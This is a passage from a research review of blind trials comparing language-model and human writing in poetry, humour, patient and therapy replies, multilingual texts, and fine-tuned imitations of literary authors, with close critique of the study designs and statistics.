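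On this account, readers made two mistakes. They mistook difficulty for machine incoherence, and because they expected to like human poems more, they took their enjoyment as evidence of a human author. The ratings fit this. Once Porter and Machery adjusted for how highly each reader had rated each poem, readers were no longer more likely to take ChatGPT's poems for human. Chen and colleagues found that each extra point for quality raised the chance of a "human" guess by 11.5 percentage points, and the increase was almost the same for both kinds of poem.

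This doesn't establish whether readers judged the poem's quality or its authorship first. They rated the poem before guessing who wrote it, but the consent page had told them that the study was about authorship. Some may have suspected while reading that a machine wrote the poem and marked it down for that. Others may have wanted their two answers to agree.

### Was it a fair test of poetry?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks that ChatGPT's poems were bad and easy to spot. In *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he examined all 50 imitations. One was just lines from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, 47 had a regular alternating beat and 42 consisted of four-line stanzas. Only the Shakespeare imitations, which were sonnets, had any of the style of the poet they imitated. A simple rule about stanzas and rhyme would correctly classify about 88% of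 the poems as written by ChatGPT or by a person.

Davis is right that "indistinguishable" is too strong, since a reader who knew ChatGPT's habits could often have told the poems apart. There was weak evidence that Porter and Machery's readers misread the main clue, taking rhyme as a sign of a human author, although 89% of ChatGPT's poems rhymed throughout and only 40% of the poets' did. But the criticism makes the preference more surprising, because an old model, a one-line prompt and no selection of poems all put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation and adds that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem to Whitman may be reasonable.

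The choice of human poems is a more serious problem. Porter and Machery skipped each poet's ten most popular poems on the website they used, presumably so that readers wouldn't recognise them, but this also removed the poems people like most. Four of the five Chaucer poems were in Middle English, which few general readers can follow. Davis suggests that poets with wider appeal, such as Rudyard Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker, might have done better.

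Also, about 90% of the readers in the guessing experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. General readers' opinions of poems only loosely follow those of poetry editors. Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, ranked 90 poems by where they had appeared, and the set of non-expert ratings that matched this ranking most closely had a correlation of only 0.38 with it.

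This gap is much older than AI. Davis recalls an experiment from the 1920s in which the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without their authors' names. Many praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes, while a sonnet by John Donne was poorly received. So readers can prefer easier verse to famous poems even when people wrote both, and Porter and Machery's result may reflect the difference between easy and difficult poetry more than the difference between machines and people.

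Readers also had very little time. Porter and Machery paid people in the rating experiment $2.00, which they give as $11.99 an hour, so a typical reader took about ten minutes, or one minute to read each poem and answer 15 questions about it. Porter and Machery say that the human poems reward close study in a way that ChatGPT's may not. Their trial measured first impressions, so it can't show which poems people would prefer after reading them several times.

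### Newer models and other languages

A Czech trial tested a newer model against less famous poems. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, gave GPT-4.5 the beginnings of 16 poems, asked for one more stanza of each, and compared its unedited stanzas with the poets' own. The 126 native speakers, mostly young adults, never saw both versions of a stanza. They guessed the author correctly 45.8% of the time and liked GPT-4.5's stanzas more, giving them an average of 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.4 for the poets'. Neither average is above the midpoint, so readers weren't enthusiastic about either.

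The poems came from two genres: modern poetry, mostly free verse from a literary magazine, and nonsense verse by three well-known twentieth-century poets.

| Rating (0 to 4) | Modern, GPT-4.5 | Modern, human | Nonsense, GPT-4.5 | Nonsense, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes sense | 2.49 | 1.61 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| Imaginative | 2.30 | 1.78 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| Playful | 1.86 | 1.64 | 2.40 | 2.56 |

Readers found GPT-4.5's modern stanzas more sensible and more imaginative than the human ones, and identified the author correctly only 40% of the time. In nonsense verse, where a poem doesn't need to make sense, GPT-4.5 had neither advantage, and readers identified the author correctly 51% of the time. Porter and Machery's explanation would predict this difference. It also gives some support to Davis, since two of the nonsense poets wrote playful, accessible verse, one of them for children. But with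 only 16 pairs of stanzas, the difference between the genres could come from the particular poems.

*Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 haiku by six models with 12 by people that had won contest prizes. It included only machine haiku that followed the rules on length and contained a word for the season. The 144 Japanese university students gave both kinds largely similar ratings, even though four of the six models were small open ones. The students could identify haiku by some of the small models (67% correct for a version of Llama 2), but not those by GPT-5 (49%) or Gemini 2.5 (50%). Perhaps the models had no lead because a haiku is too short to be difficult in the way that an Eliot poem is.

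The age of the model matters in poetry, as it does in fiction. In trials with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, readers generally rated human poems higher, according to the review by Marklová and colleagues.

Readers with more training in literature have not been much better at spotting machine poems. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months coaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poems through workshop-style critique and revision. Fifty humanities students and graduates then judged its poems to be human 52% of the time and poems by well-known poets 54% of the time. With 150 judgements for each group of poems, a real difference of 15 points is still possible.

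Two other trials had similar results with smaller panels. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers who knew English poetry made 320 judgements, of which 45% were correct. They judged 54% of the machine poems to be human-written, but only 43% of the poems that people had written. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four readers with over ten years of schooling in classical Chinese poetry could not reliably identify machine-written verse. All three trials tested whether readers could tell who wrote the poems, not which poems they preferred.

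### Jokes and satirical headlines

Humour is a useful comparison because readers can tell whether a joke is funny without studying it. Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, compared GPT-3.5's humour with that of ordinary people in one blind trial and that of professional comedy writers in another.

In the first study, 105 online workers each answered nine comic prompts. They invented meanings for acronyms such as "C.O.W.", filled in blanks such as the name of a little-known room in the White House, and described bad experiences such as a friend's terrible singing. ChatGPT wrote 20 answers to each prompt. Another 200 online workers rated a random selection of the answers for funniness from 0 to 6, without knowing who wrote them. ChatGPT averaged 2.63 and the human writers 2.20. About 70% of the raters scored ChatGPT higher on average, and 27% scored the people higher. ChatGPT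 did best at describing bad experiences, where it outscored 87% of the human writers, even though its developers had trained it to avoid being offensive.

The human writers in the first trial were laypeople paid $2.58 for nine jokes. For the second trial, Gorenz and Schwarz used headlines from *The Onion*, an American satirical news site with professional writers. They showed ChatGPT 50 headlines from the site's "Local" section and asked for 20 new ones in that style. A group of 217 psychology students then rated a mix of headlines from both sources. *The Onion* averaged 2.49 and ChatGPT 2.37, which was not a statistically significant difference. The top-rated headline, "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can’t Describe It Properly", was ChatGPT's.

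The evidence slightly favours the professionals, although Gorenz and Schwarz conclude that ChatGPT was no less funny. Going by each student's average ratings, 49% preferred *The Onion*, 37% preferred ChatGPT and the rest had no preference. Among students who had a preference, 57% chose *The Onion*. If students had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so a small preference for the professionals is quite possible. Students found neither source very funny, with all four averages below the midpoint of the scale.

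Skilled people also beat language models in a trial of *oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) divides human answers into high, middle and low tiers, and human judges placed the language models' answers below the middle tier. But language models acting as judges rated such answers about as highly as the best human ones.

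Human judges often disagree about jokes. *HumorGen* (2026), which tests a system for writing jokes, had three people judge 60 pairs of jokes blind. All three agreed on only 19 pairs, and they would have agreed on about 15 if they had chosen at random. Gorenz and Schwarz's first trial, with 10,800 ratings of over a thousand jokes, is more reliable than most.

### How poetry and humour compare with short fiction

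The results for poetry broadly match those for short fiction. General readers who don't know the author rarely prefer the human text, and they tend to think people wrote the poems they like. The machine's lead over famous English poets is larger than its lead in most of the fiction trials, and it appeared with GPT-3.5, whose stories only tied with those by undergraduates. The difference probably lies in the human texts, since many canonical poems are harder to follow on one reading than a student's story.

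The preference holds less well for humour. ChatGPT beat lay writers, but the professionals at *The Onion* did at least as well as ChatGPT, and the better human *oogiri* answers beat the models. The standing of the human writers seems to matter in humour, whereas it made almost no difference in fiction. The *Onion* comparison is from 2023, so it can't show whether current models have caught up with professional comedy writers.

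## Does the preference hold for factual, practical and persuasive writing?

Readers also often prefer the language model's version of practical writing, such as a doctor's reply or a news report, which people read for information rather than pleasure. The margin is sometimes much wider than in fiction, but it depends heavily on the length of the two texts and on how much effort the human writer made. Readers may prefer an answer without noticing that it is wrong.

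### Answers to patients' questions

The best-known trial dates from the month after ChatGPT's release. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer doctors answer medical questions from the public, and put each one to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Three members of a panel of five health professionals compared each ChatGPT answer with the one a doctor had posted, without knowing which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgements. When the judges' ratings were averaged, 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers were good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors'. The five judges also co-wrote the paper, which could have influenced them.

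The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The doctor replied that it sounded fine, advised flushing the eye after any chemical splash, and gave the number of a poison helpline. ChatGPT said it was sorry about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye, listed symptoms that would need urgent care, and said that blindness was unlikely. All three judges preferred ChatGPT's answer. For a question about a head injury, the judges rated the doctor's list of warning signs slightly higher for quality, but all three preferred ChatGPT's answer, which they found much more empathetic.

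Later trials mostly had similar results. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample, and ChatGPT's answers again scored higher for quality and empathy, and also for liking and trust. A 2026 review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that AI scored about one standard deviation higher for empathy on average. By the formula used for short fiction, that corresponds to a win rate of about 76%.

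The lead was smaller when most of the judges were patients. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 people, nearly all current or past patients of Duke University's health system. The survey used three invented messages, about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors wrote their usual kind of reply, and GPT-3.5 wrote longer ones. GPT-3.5's replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale and 0.43 points higher for how cared for readers felt. Readers were satisfied with 85% of its replies and 76% of the doctors'. With only three messages, the result depends a lot on those particular replies.

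### Does the lead survive when length is matched?

Machine replies are longer in nearly all of these trials. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, the specialists' median answer was 47 words, while the medians for four chatbots ranged from 97.5 to 239.5. Longer answers also got higher marks for quality (a correlation of 0.36), mainly because the specialists' longer answers scored better than their shorter ones. Readers therefore seem to reward longer answers from people as well.

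Ayers and colleagues checked the effect of length by looking separately at the doctors' longer answers.

| Doctors' answers included | Win rate of ChatGPT's answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.6% | 75.0% to 81.8% |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% | 66.3% to 76.9% |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% | 54.0% to 69.3% |

Against the longest quarter of doctors' answers, ChatGPT's lead over parity shrinks from 28.6 points to 12. The lengths are still far from equal, because that quarter starts at about 62 words, less than a third of ChatGPT's average. Comparing answers of equal length might have removed the lead altogether. But doctors who wrote more probably also took more care, so the table can't separate the effect of length from that of effort.

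A trial at an emergency eye clinic in Split, Croatia, matched the texts much more closely. *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues, 2025) compared discharge notes written by eye doctors with explanations GPT-5 wrote from the same facts. Both versions had a target of 130 to 150 words and used the same headings and layout. The 129 patients read both without knowing who had written them. For empathy, the doctors' text scored 4.30 out of 5 and GPT-5's scored 3.97. Ratings for clarity, usefulness, trust and other qualities did not differ significantly. Of the 90 patients who had a preference, 47.8% chose GPT-5's version.

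With 90 choices, the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 58%. That rules out a lead as large as the one on Reddit, but not a slight lead like those in most of the fiction trials. The match wasn't perfect, because the researchers changed only the layout of the doctors' notes and could not always reach the target length. GPT-5 also had instructions not to add medical content, so the trial removed two advantages at once, the extra words and the extra information.

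Matching the lengths of the replies is better for finding out who writes better, but not for finding out which reply a patient would rather receive, since a longer reply may help more. Most of the medical trials test which reply a patient would rather receive, but people often cite them as if they tested who writes better.

Trials that stop after one reply have a related problem. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found that doctors' first replies were often a series of questions, apparently to gather information for a diagnosis. Chatbots usually listed possible explanations straight away. A judge who sees only the first reply will probably mark down the doctor for not answering, even if asking questions was the right thing to do.

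### Hurried and unpaid writers

The Reddit doctors were volunteers, and many answered in a sentence or two. Doctors did much better in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, a trial with questions about inflammatory bowel disease. Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 48.4% of 1,578 judgements. They rated 76% of its answers good or very good, nearly the same share as in the Reddit trial. The doctors' share was 69%, compared with 22% on Reddit. The judges in the two trials may have used the scale differently, but it looks as though ChatGPT's answers were about as good in both and the doctors' answers were much better in the second.

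Three trials of therapy and emotional support used human writers who should have been harder to beat. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) recruited 13 experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and told them they were competing against ChatGPT. The experts had a month to reply to short scenes from couple therapy and then voted for the best replies. The researchers used GPT-4 to choose the best of several ChatGPT replies in a similar way. For each of 18 scenes, 830 American adults each read one of the two winning replies, chosen at random. They could barely tell who had written it, correctly identifying 56% of the therapists' replies and 51% of ChatGPT's.

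Readers answered five questions about each reply on a seven-point scale, including whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it. ChatGPT averaged 27.7 out of 35 and the therapists 26.1, a gap of about a third of a point per question. Hatch and colleagues call this a large effect (*d* = 1.63). But on the usual definition of *d*, that would mean readers' scores typically varied by only about one point on a 30-point range, which is hardly believable. The figure probably uses a narrower measure of spread, so it shouldn't be converted into a win rate.

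ChatGPT's replies were also 1.9 times as long. Hatch and colleagues adjusted for length only in the scores software gave the texts, not in the readers' ratings. In the software's scores, ChatGPT's lead in empathy fell from a *d* of 0.75 to 0.25 after they adjusted for length and the number of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. With only 36 replies, that estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive.

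*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found a much clearer lead for GPT-4. In four experiments, 556 people read first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, then a reply by a person and one by GPT-4. Readers who saw no author labels chose GPT-4's reply 68% of the time over those of laypeople selected for their compassionate replies, and 74% of the time over those of trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. GPT-4's lead in compassion was bigger for bad experiences than for good ones.

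The crisis volunteers were trained for telephone calls, and that training may not help much with writing. In a supplementary comparison, readers found the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of the selected laypeople. The readers were also onlookers, and someone in distress might react differently to the same words.

Professional advice columnists are probably the most suitable human writers in these trials, since writing advice is their job. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) used six columns from the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, in which psychologists and other clinicians answered readers' letters at a median length of 834 words. GPT-4 had access to 20 other columns and instructions to copy their style. Forty-three psychologists and psychotherapists judged 104 pairs of answers without being told who wrote them.

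| Rating (1 to 5) | GPT-4 | Columnists | Approximate win rate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 (difference not significant) | 57% |
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 59% |

The win rates use the same formula as before and are much closer to the results for short fiction than to the 78.6% on Reddit, although one columnist wrote four of the six human answers. As in the fiction trials, the judges credited people with the texts they liked. They preferred the answer they thought an expert had written in nearly 94% of cases, but they guessed authorship no better than chance.

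Some trials compared human writing with writing by people who had a model's help. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 health professionals rated explanations about end-of-life care. They gave high marks for empathy to about 43% of those written by doctors, 42% of those written by a model, and 85% of those drafted by a model and revised by a doctor. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (2026) found that Nigerian health workers wrote replies 60% longer with GPT's help. Lay judges found these replies more caring than the unaided ones in 57.6% of comparisons.

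### Can readers prefer a wrong answer?

Ayers and colleagues did not assess accuracy separately, but *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology* did, using 20 questions about enlarged prostates. Five volunteers without medical training ranked six answers to each question, four by urologists and two by chatbots. The chatbots' average rank was 2.6 and the urologists' was 3.9, where 1 is best. Two specialists then scored the chatbots' answers as almost as accurate as the urologists', at 4.5 and 4.6 respectively.

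In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, by contrast, evaluators at three levels of expertise compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment, and preferred the physicians' in 97% to 100% of cases. The most expert evaluator found factual errors in 56% of ChatGPT's answers and 17% of the physicians'. Errors can't fully explain the preference, because this evaluator found none in 31 of ChatGPT's answers and still preferred the physician's answer every time. The evaluators agreed much less about which answers contained errors than about which were better.

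*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* found a similar difference when a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. For general patient education, the panel's ratings of completeness and trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the doctors and the chatbot. For messages about medical decisions, 49% of the ratings of the chatbot's replies were in the two lowest categories for trustworthiness, compared with 7% for the doctors' replies. A model trained on a lot of medical text can explain a disease well in general terms, but advice about one patient's treatment depends more on details and clinical judgement.

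These two trials don't show that readers always notice poor advice. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes an MIT experiment in which people often trusted medical advice from AI more than from clinicians, even when the AI was demonstrably wrong. *But it sounded confident* (2026) found that people often recognised a chatbot's inaccurate advice but sometimes missed it, particularly for conditions that seemed low-risk. That study had no human-written advice for comparison. A high win rate among lay readers is therefore weak evidence that an answer is safe to follow.

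### Essays, news and summaries in nine languages

Most trials of other practical writing are in English, but *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) covered 16 collections of texts in nine languages and nine domains. The texts included news, student essays, summaries, encyclopedia entries and answers from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the machine versions. The final paper appeared at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

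Nineteen annotators, all researchers or students who worked with language models, judged nearly 9,000 examples in their native languages. They identified the human text correctly 87.6% of the time on average. Ten annotators then said which texts they preferred in six of the collections. They could choose the human text, a machine text from the original prompt, a machine text from an improved prompt, or none.

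| Kind of text | Correct identification | What the annotators preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese answers on Zhihu | 98% to 100% | Mostly the human text, with large differences between people |
| Chinese student essays | 97% to 98% | Mostly the human text |
| News in seven collections | 80% to 100% | Tested only in Russian: one annotator preferred human texts, two machine texts |
| Arabic and Russian summaries | 80% to 82% | A machine text in at least two-thirds of cases |
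| Arabic tweets | 50% | A machine text in at least two-thirds of cases |
| Kazakh and Vietnamese Wikipedia entries | 51% to 80% | Not tested |

Overall, the annotators chose the human text about half the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that people prefer human writing when they recognise it and tend to prefer machine writing when they don't. However, two of the three texts were by machines. Picking at random would give a machine text two-thirds of the time, so the results for summaries and tweets could reflect little more than indifference. The overall share for human texts, by contrast, is more than the one-third expected by chance. That comparison may overstate the preference for human writing if the two machine texts were nearly alike, because they would have split the votes of annotators who liked that kind of text.

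The trial was also not really blind for essays and Zhihu answers, because an annotator who is right 98% of the time knows who wrote the text without a label. Wang and colleagues suggest that a bias towards other people then affects which text annotators prefer. Readers may also have disliked the same features that let them identify the machine's writing. The annotators described the machine essays as wordy, abstract and lecturing, with abrupt transitions, and the human essays as more sincere and coherent. The essays aren't a fair comparison either, because the main collection didn't include the original questions, so for most of the essays the models answered questions from other exams.

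Even these few readers had very different tastes. One annotator chose the human answer for only seven of the 300 Zhihu questions, while another chose it for 284. On a separate set of 100 emotional questions, about topics such as break-ups and depression, three of four annotators preferred the machine's answers according to the paper's main text, but two did according to its appendix. Some of the human answers were harsh or sarcastic, which one annotator particularly disliked.

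### Why these annotators detected so much

An accuracy of 87.6% is far above the 39% and 52% in Sears and Weisberg's studies of short stories. One reason is that the annotators had plenty of experience with language models. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which frequent users of these models were right more than 90% of the time, while people with little or no experience scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese. Some annotators also saw labelled examples before they began, and many judged hundreds of texts from the same source, which gave them time to learn the patterns in a model's writing.

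Most of the tests also showed a human text beside a machine text and asked which was which. Sears and Weisberg's readers saw pairs too, so the pairing can't explain the whole difference. But the annotators did worse when they saw only one text at a time, scoring 80% on Russian academic summaries and 50% on Arabic tweets.

The texts were also easier to tell apart. Many machine texts had bullet points, bold type or the symbols that chatbots use for headings, and human texts had typing errors and hashtags. In several of the news collections, the model had only a headline to work from, so its article was vague where the real one had names, dates and figures. Short stories don't have this problem, because the author can make everything up.

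Wang and colleagues then asked the annotators to write better prompts, which told the models to include specific details and avoid formulaic structure. Average accuracy fell to 72.5% on the 13 collections they retested. So a good part of the original accuracy depended on the models' default style and formatting, but experienced readers still did much better than chance.

### Moral advice, advertising and scientific titles

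Readers have also rated models above professional writers in moral advice and advertising. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, an advice column in *The New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023), professional content creators and GPT-4 wrote advertisements for products and persuasive messages for campaigns. Readers who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's versions higher, though these ratings don't show whether the advertisements would lead to sales.

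For science writing, the clearest comparison covers only titles, which are a small part of writing a good paper. *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* took 50 papers from ten leading medical journals, and 21 raters chose between each published title and one by ChatGPT. They picked ChatGPT's title in 61.8% of 1,049 choices, and 16 of the 21 preferred its titles overall. This result is more convincing than many of the medical ones because titles are too short for extra length to add much information, and the human titles had already appeared in leading journals.

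### Where the lead is largest and where it disappears

| Trial | Human writers | Model | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Volunteer doctors on Reddit | GPT-3.5 | 5 health professionals | Machine preferred in 78.6% of judgements |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, third experiment | Crisis-line volunteers | GPT-4 | 126 online readers without labels | Machine preferred in 74% |
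| *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* | Authors of medical papers | ChatGPT | 21 raters | Machine preferred in 61.8% |
| Franke Föyen and colleagues | Newspaper advice columnists | GPT-4 | 43 mental health clinicians | Machine slightly ahead |
| Hatch and colleagues | Therapists and other experts | GPT-4 | 830 American adults | Machine slightly ahead |
| *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* | Doctors | ChatGPT | Evaluators making 1,578 judgements | Machine preferred in 48.4% |
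| Samardzic and colleagues | Eye doctors, similar length | GPT-5 | 129 patients | Machine preferred by 47.8% of those with a preference |
| *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | Physicians advising on drugs | ChatGPT | 3 evaluators | Human preferred in 97% to 100% |

Readers prefer language models' writing most strongly in short replies to worried or unhappy people, when the human writers are volunteers. The preference is small when the human writers are newspaper columnists or therapists who knew about the comparison. It disappears when doctors write better answers or the two texts are about the same length, and readers prefer the human answers when the question calls for specialist judgement about treatment.

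In short fiction, newer models did better and the standing of the human writers hardly mattered, but here the oldest model in the table has the biggest lead and the newest has none. The human writers and the lengths of the answers also changed, and these changes probably affected the results more than the model did, so the pattern doesn't mean that models have become worse at answering patients.

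The evidence is thinnest for longer factual writing. Wang and colleagues had only a few annotators for each collection, all specialists in language models, and schoolchildren wrote the essays. No general readers in these trials compared full news articles or essays by professional writers with a current model's work on the same brief. The trials of therapy and emotional support also need repeating with a word limit, since warm replies are usually longer than brisk ones.

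## When do trained readers prefer the human text, and what reverses their choice?

Readers with professional or graduate training in writing usually prefer the human text when the model has only been prompted. That preference can disappear or reverse when the model is fine-tuned on one author's books. Most of the evidence for the reversal comes from a single large trial, so the strength of that finding depends heavily on the trial's design.

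### Two early wins for human writers

In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had ten expert writers judge 48 stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 by language models. The experts applied 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending felt earned. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the *New Yorker* stories.

*Pron vs Prompt*, from the same year, pitted GPT-4 against Patricio Pron, an award-winning Argentine novelist. Each supplied 30 titles, and both wrote a short piece for all 60. Critics and literary scholars gave the pieces 5,400 ratings in total, and Pron won easily.

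Both trials compared prompted models with established professional writers. An expert who prefers Pron to GPT-4 may be responding to Pron's skill, the model's default style, or both. Chakrabarty's next trial separates these explanations better because it compared the same human passages with the output of both prompted and fine-tuned models.

### Fifty authors and their imitators

Chakrabarty and colleagues worked with five doctoral students in English literature to choose 50 admired authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author, they summarized a real passage in detail. The task was to write a new passage of up to 450 words from the summary, in the author's voice.

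Nearly all of the 28 human writers were students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They chose which authors to imitate and earned $75 a passage. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 human passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author from the same instructions. The fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o covered only 30 of the authors, all living. Each copy wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with all three human passages for the same author.

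The same 28 writers then served as the trained readers, but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates born in the United States or Britain, up from 131 in an earlier version of the study. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, for a total of 10,920 judgements. Half were about quality and half about style. For style, the readers also saw the author's original passage.

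### What fine-tuning changed

| Machine text | Question | Trained readers: odds ratio (win rate) | General readers: odds ratio (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Trained readers preferred the human passages to the prompted ones for both quality and style, while general readers slightly preferred the prompted passages for quality and had no clear preference on style. After fine-tuning, both groups chose the machine's passage more often than the human one, general readers by a wider margin. This difference between the groups had not been statistically significant with fewer general readers.

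After the AI was fine-tuned, experts chose its passages 2.9 times as often as the human ones for style and 1.4 times as often for quality. Some reporters have mistaken the odds ratios for these figures. The Decoder, for example, reported that experts chose the AI passages eight times more often for style and twice as often for quality.

One example is a scene from Tony Tulathimutte's *Rejection* in which a man called Kant agonises over an email telling everyone he knows that he is gay, then gets only mild, friendly replies. When prompted, GPT-4o compared the weeks that followed to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle", and all three trained readers preferred the human writer's plainer version. The fine-tuned model described the replies as "a turbocharged Like button" and used far more internet slang. All three readers preferred this version to the same human passage, and mostly praised its stronger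 narrative voice.

The averages for prompted text also hide large differences between models. These are the win rates for quality:

| Model | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |

General and trained readers disagreed most about GPT-4o. General readers liked its prompted passages better than any other model's, but trained readers chose them less than one time in five. Claude did much better with trained readers. The 95% interval for how often they preferred it on quality runs from 33% to 54%, so they may have had no real preference between Claude and the human writers on that measure, although they found its style less faithful (38%). Trained readers' dislike of prompted text therefore depended partly on the model, even among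 models of about the same age.

### How firm is the reversal?

Trained readers agreed with one another most about the quality of the fine-tuned pairs, with a kappa of 0.67, even though their choices there were split most evenly between human and machine. That kappa implies that all three readers of a pair chose the same passage about three-quarters of the time, compared with about a quarter if they had chosen independently. The machine's passage clearly won some pairs and clearly lost others, so the even split doesn't mean that readers were indifferent.

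This makes the 58% less certain than it looks. The researchers' 95% interval, 52% to 64%, allows for some readers liking machine text more than others do, but not for some passages being better than others. When readers agree this closely, three judgements of one pair give much less information than judgements of three different pairs. A common correction, for *n* judgements with *m* readers per pair, is

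$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\kappa\bigr]}.$$

With 270 judgements and three readers per pair, this gives a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 3 in the researchers' analysis. The confidence interval then runs from 49% to 67%, and even that is probably too narrow, because each machine passage appeared in three pairs. So trained readers' preference for the quality of fine-tuned text could be due to which passages they saw.

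The other results for trained readers hold up under the same correction. The interval for style after fine-tuning is 67% to 82%, well above 50%, and the interval for quality with prompting is 22% to 33%, well below it. The rise in quality from 27% to 58% is also much too large to be due to chance. Fine-tuning clearly removed trained readers' preference for the human passages, but they clearly came to prefer the machine's passages only on style.

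General readers agreed with one another much less, with kappas after fine-tuning of 0.12 for quality and 0.26 for style. Two of them judging the quality of the same pair would pick the same passage about 63% of the time, compared with 58% by chance.

### Which authors were hardest to imitate?

Readers preferred the fine-tuned passages on style for 29 of the 30 authors, with a median win rate of 83%, and on quality for 28, with a median of 67%. But each author's result combines 63 judgements by general readers with nine by trained readers, so it mostly reflects general readers' tastes. We can't conclude from these results that trained readers preferred the fine-tuned passages for nearly every author.

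| Author imitated | Machine's win rate, style | Machine's win rate, quality |
|---|---|---|
| Roxane Gay | 99% | 71% |
| Han Kang | 96% | 89% |
| Kazuo Ishiguro | 94% | 49% |
| Cheryl Strayed | 92% | 93% |
| Annie Ernaux | 51% | 56% |
| Tony Tulathimutte | 18% | 56% |

Readers overwhelmingly found the model's imitation of Ishiguro closer to his style than the human imitations, but they split evenly on which was better written. The correlation between trained readers' answers to these two questions also fell after fine-tuning, from 0.64 to 0.39. Chakrabarty and colleagues think obvious signs of machine writing had made readers less likely to choose the prompted passages on both questions.

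Tulathimutte is the only author for whom the human writers clearly won on style. In an interview published by the University of Michigan School of Information as *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon gave two reasons. Tulathimutte has written only two books, which left less text for training, and his transgressive humour and sudden changes of tone are hard to imitate without making them bland.

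The first reason doesn't fit the other results well, because the amount of training text varied about twelvefold between authors but explained less than 2% of the variation in win rates on either question. Perhaps two books are too few for an unusual voice but enough for a more conventional one, though one author is too little evidence to show that. The Decoder, by contrast, reported that the models imitated Tulathimutte as well as they did prolific writers.

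All of these results rest on one machine passage per author. Tulathimutte's 18% comes from comparing one passage with three human ones, and a second attempt by the same model might have done much better. Compared with prompting for the same author, fine-tuning raised the machine passages' win rate by a median of 34 points for style but only 13 for quality, and for six authors it did not raise the quality win rate at all.

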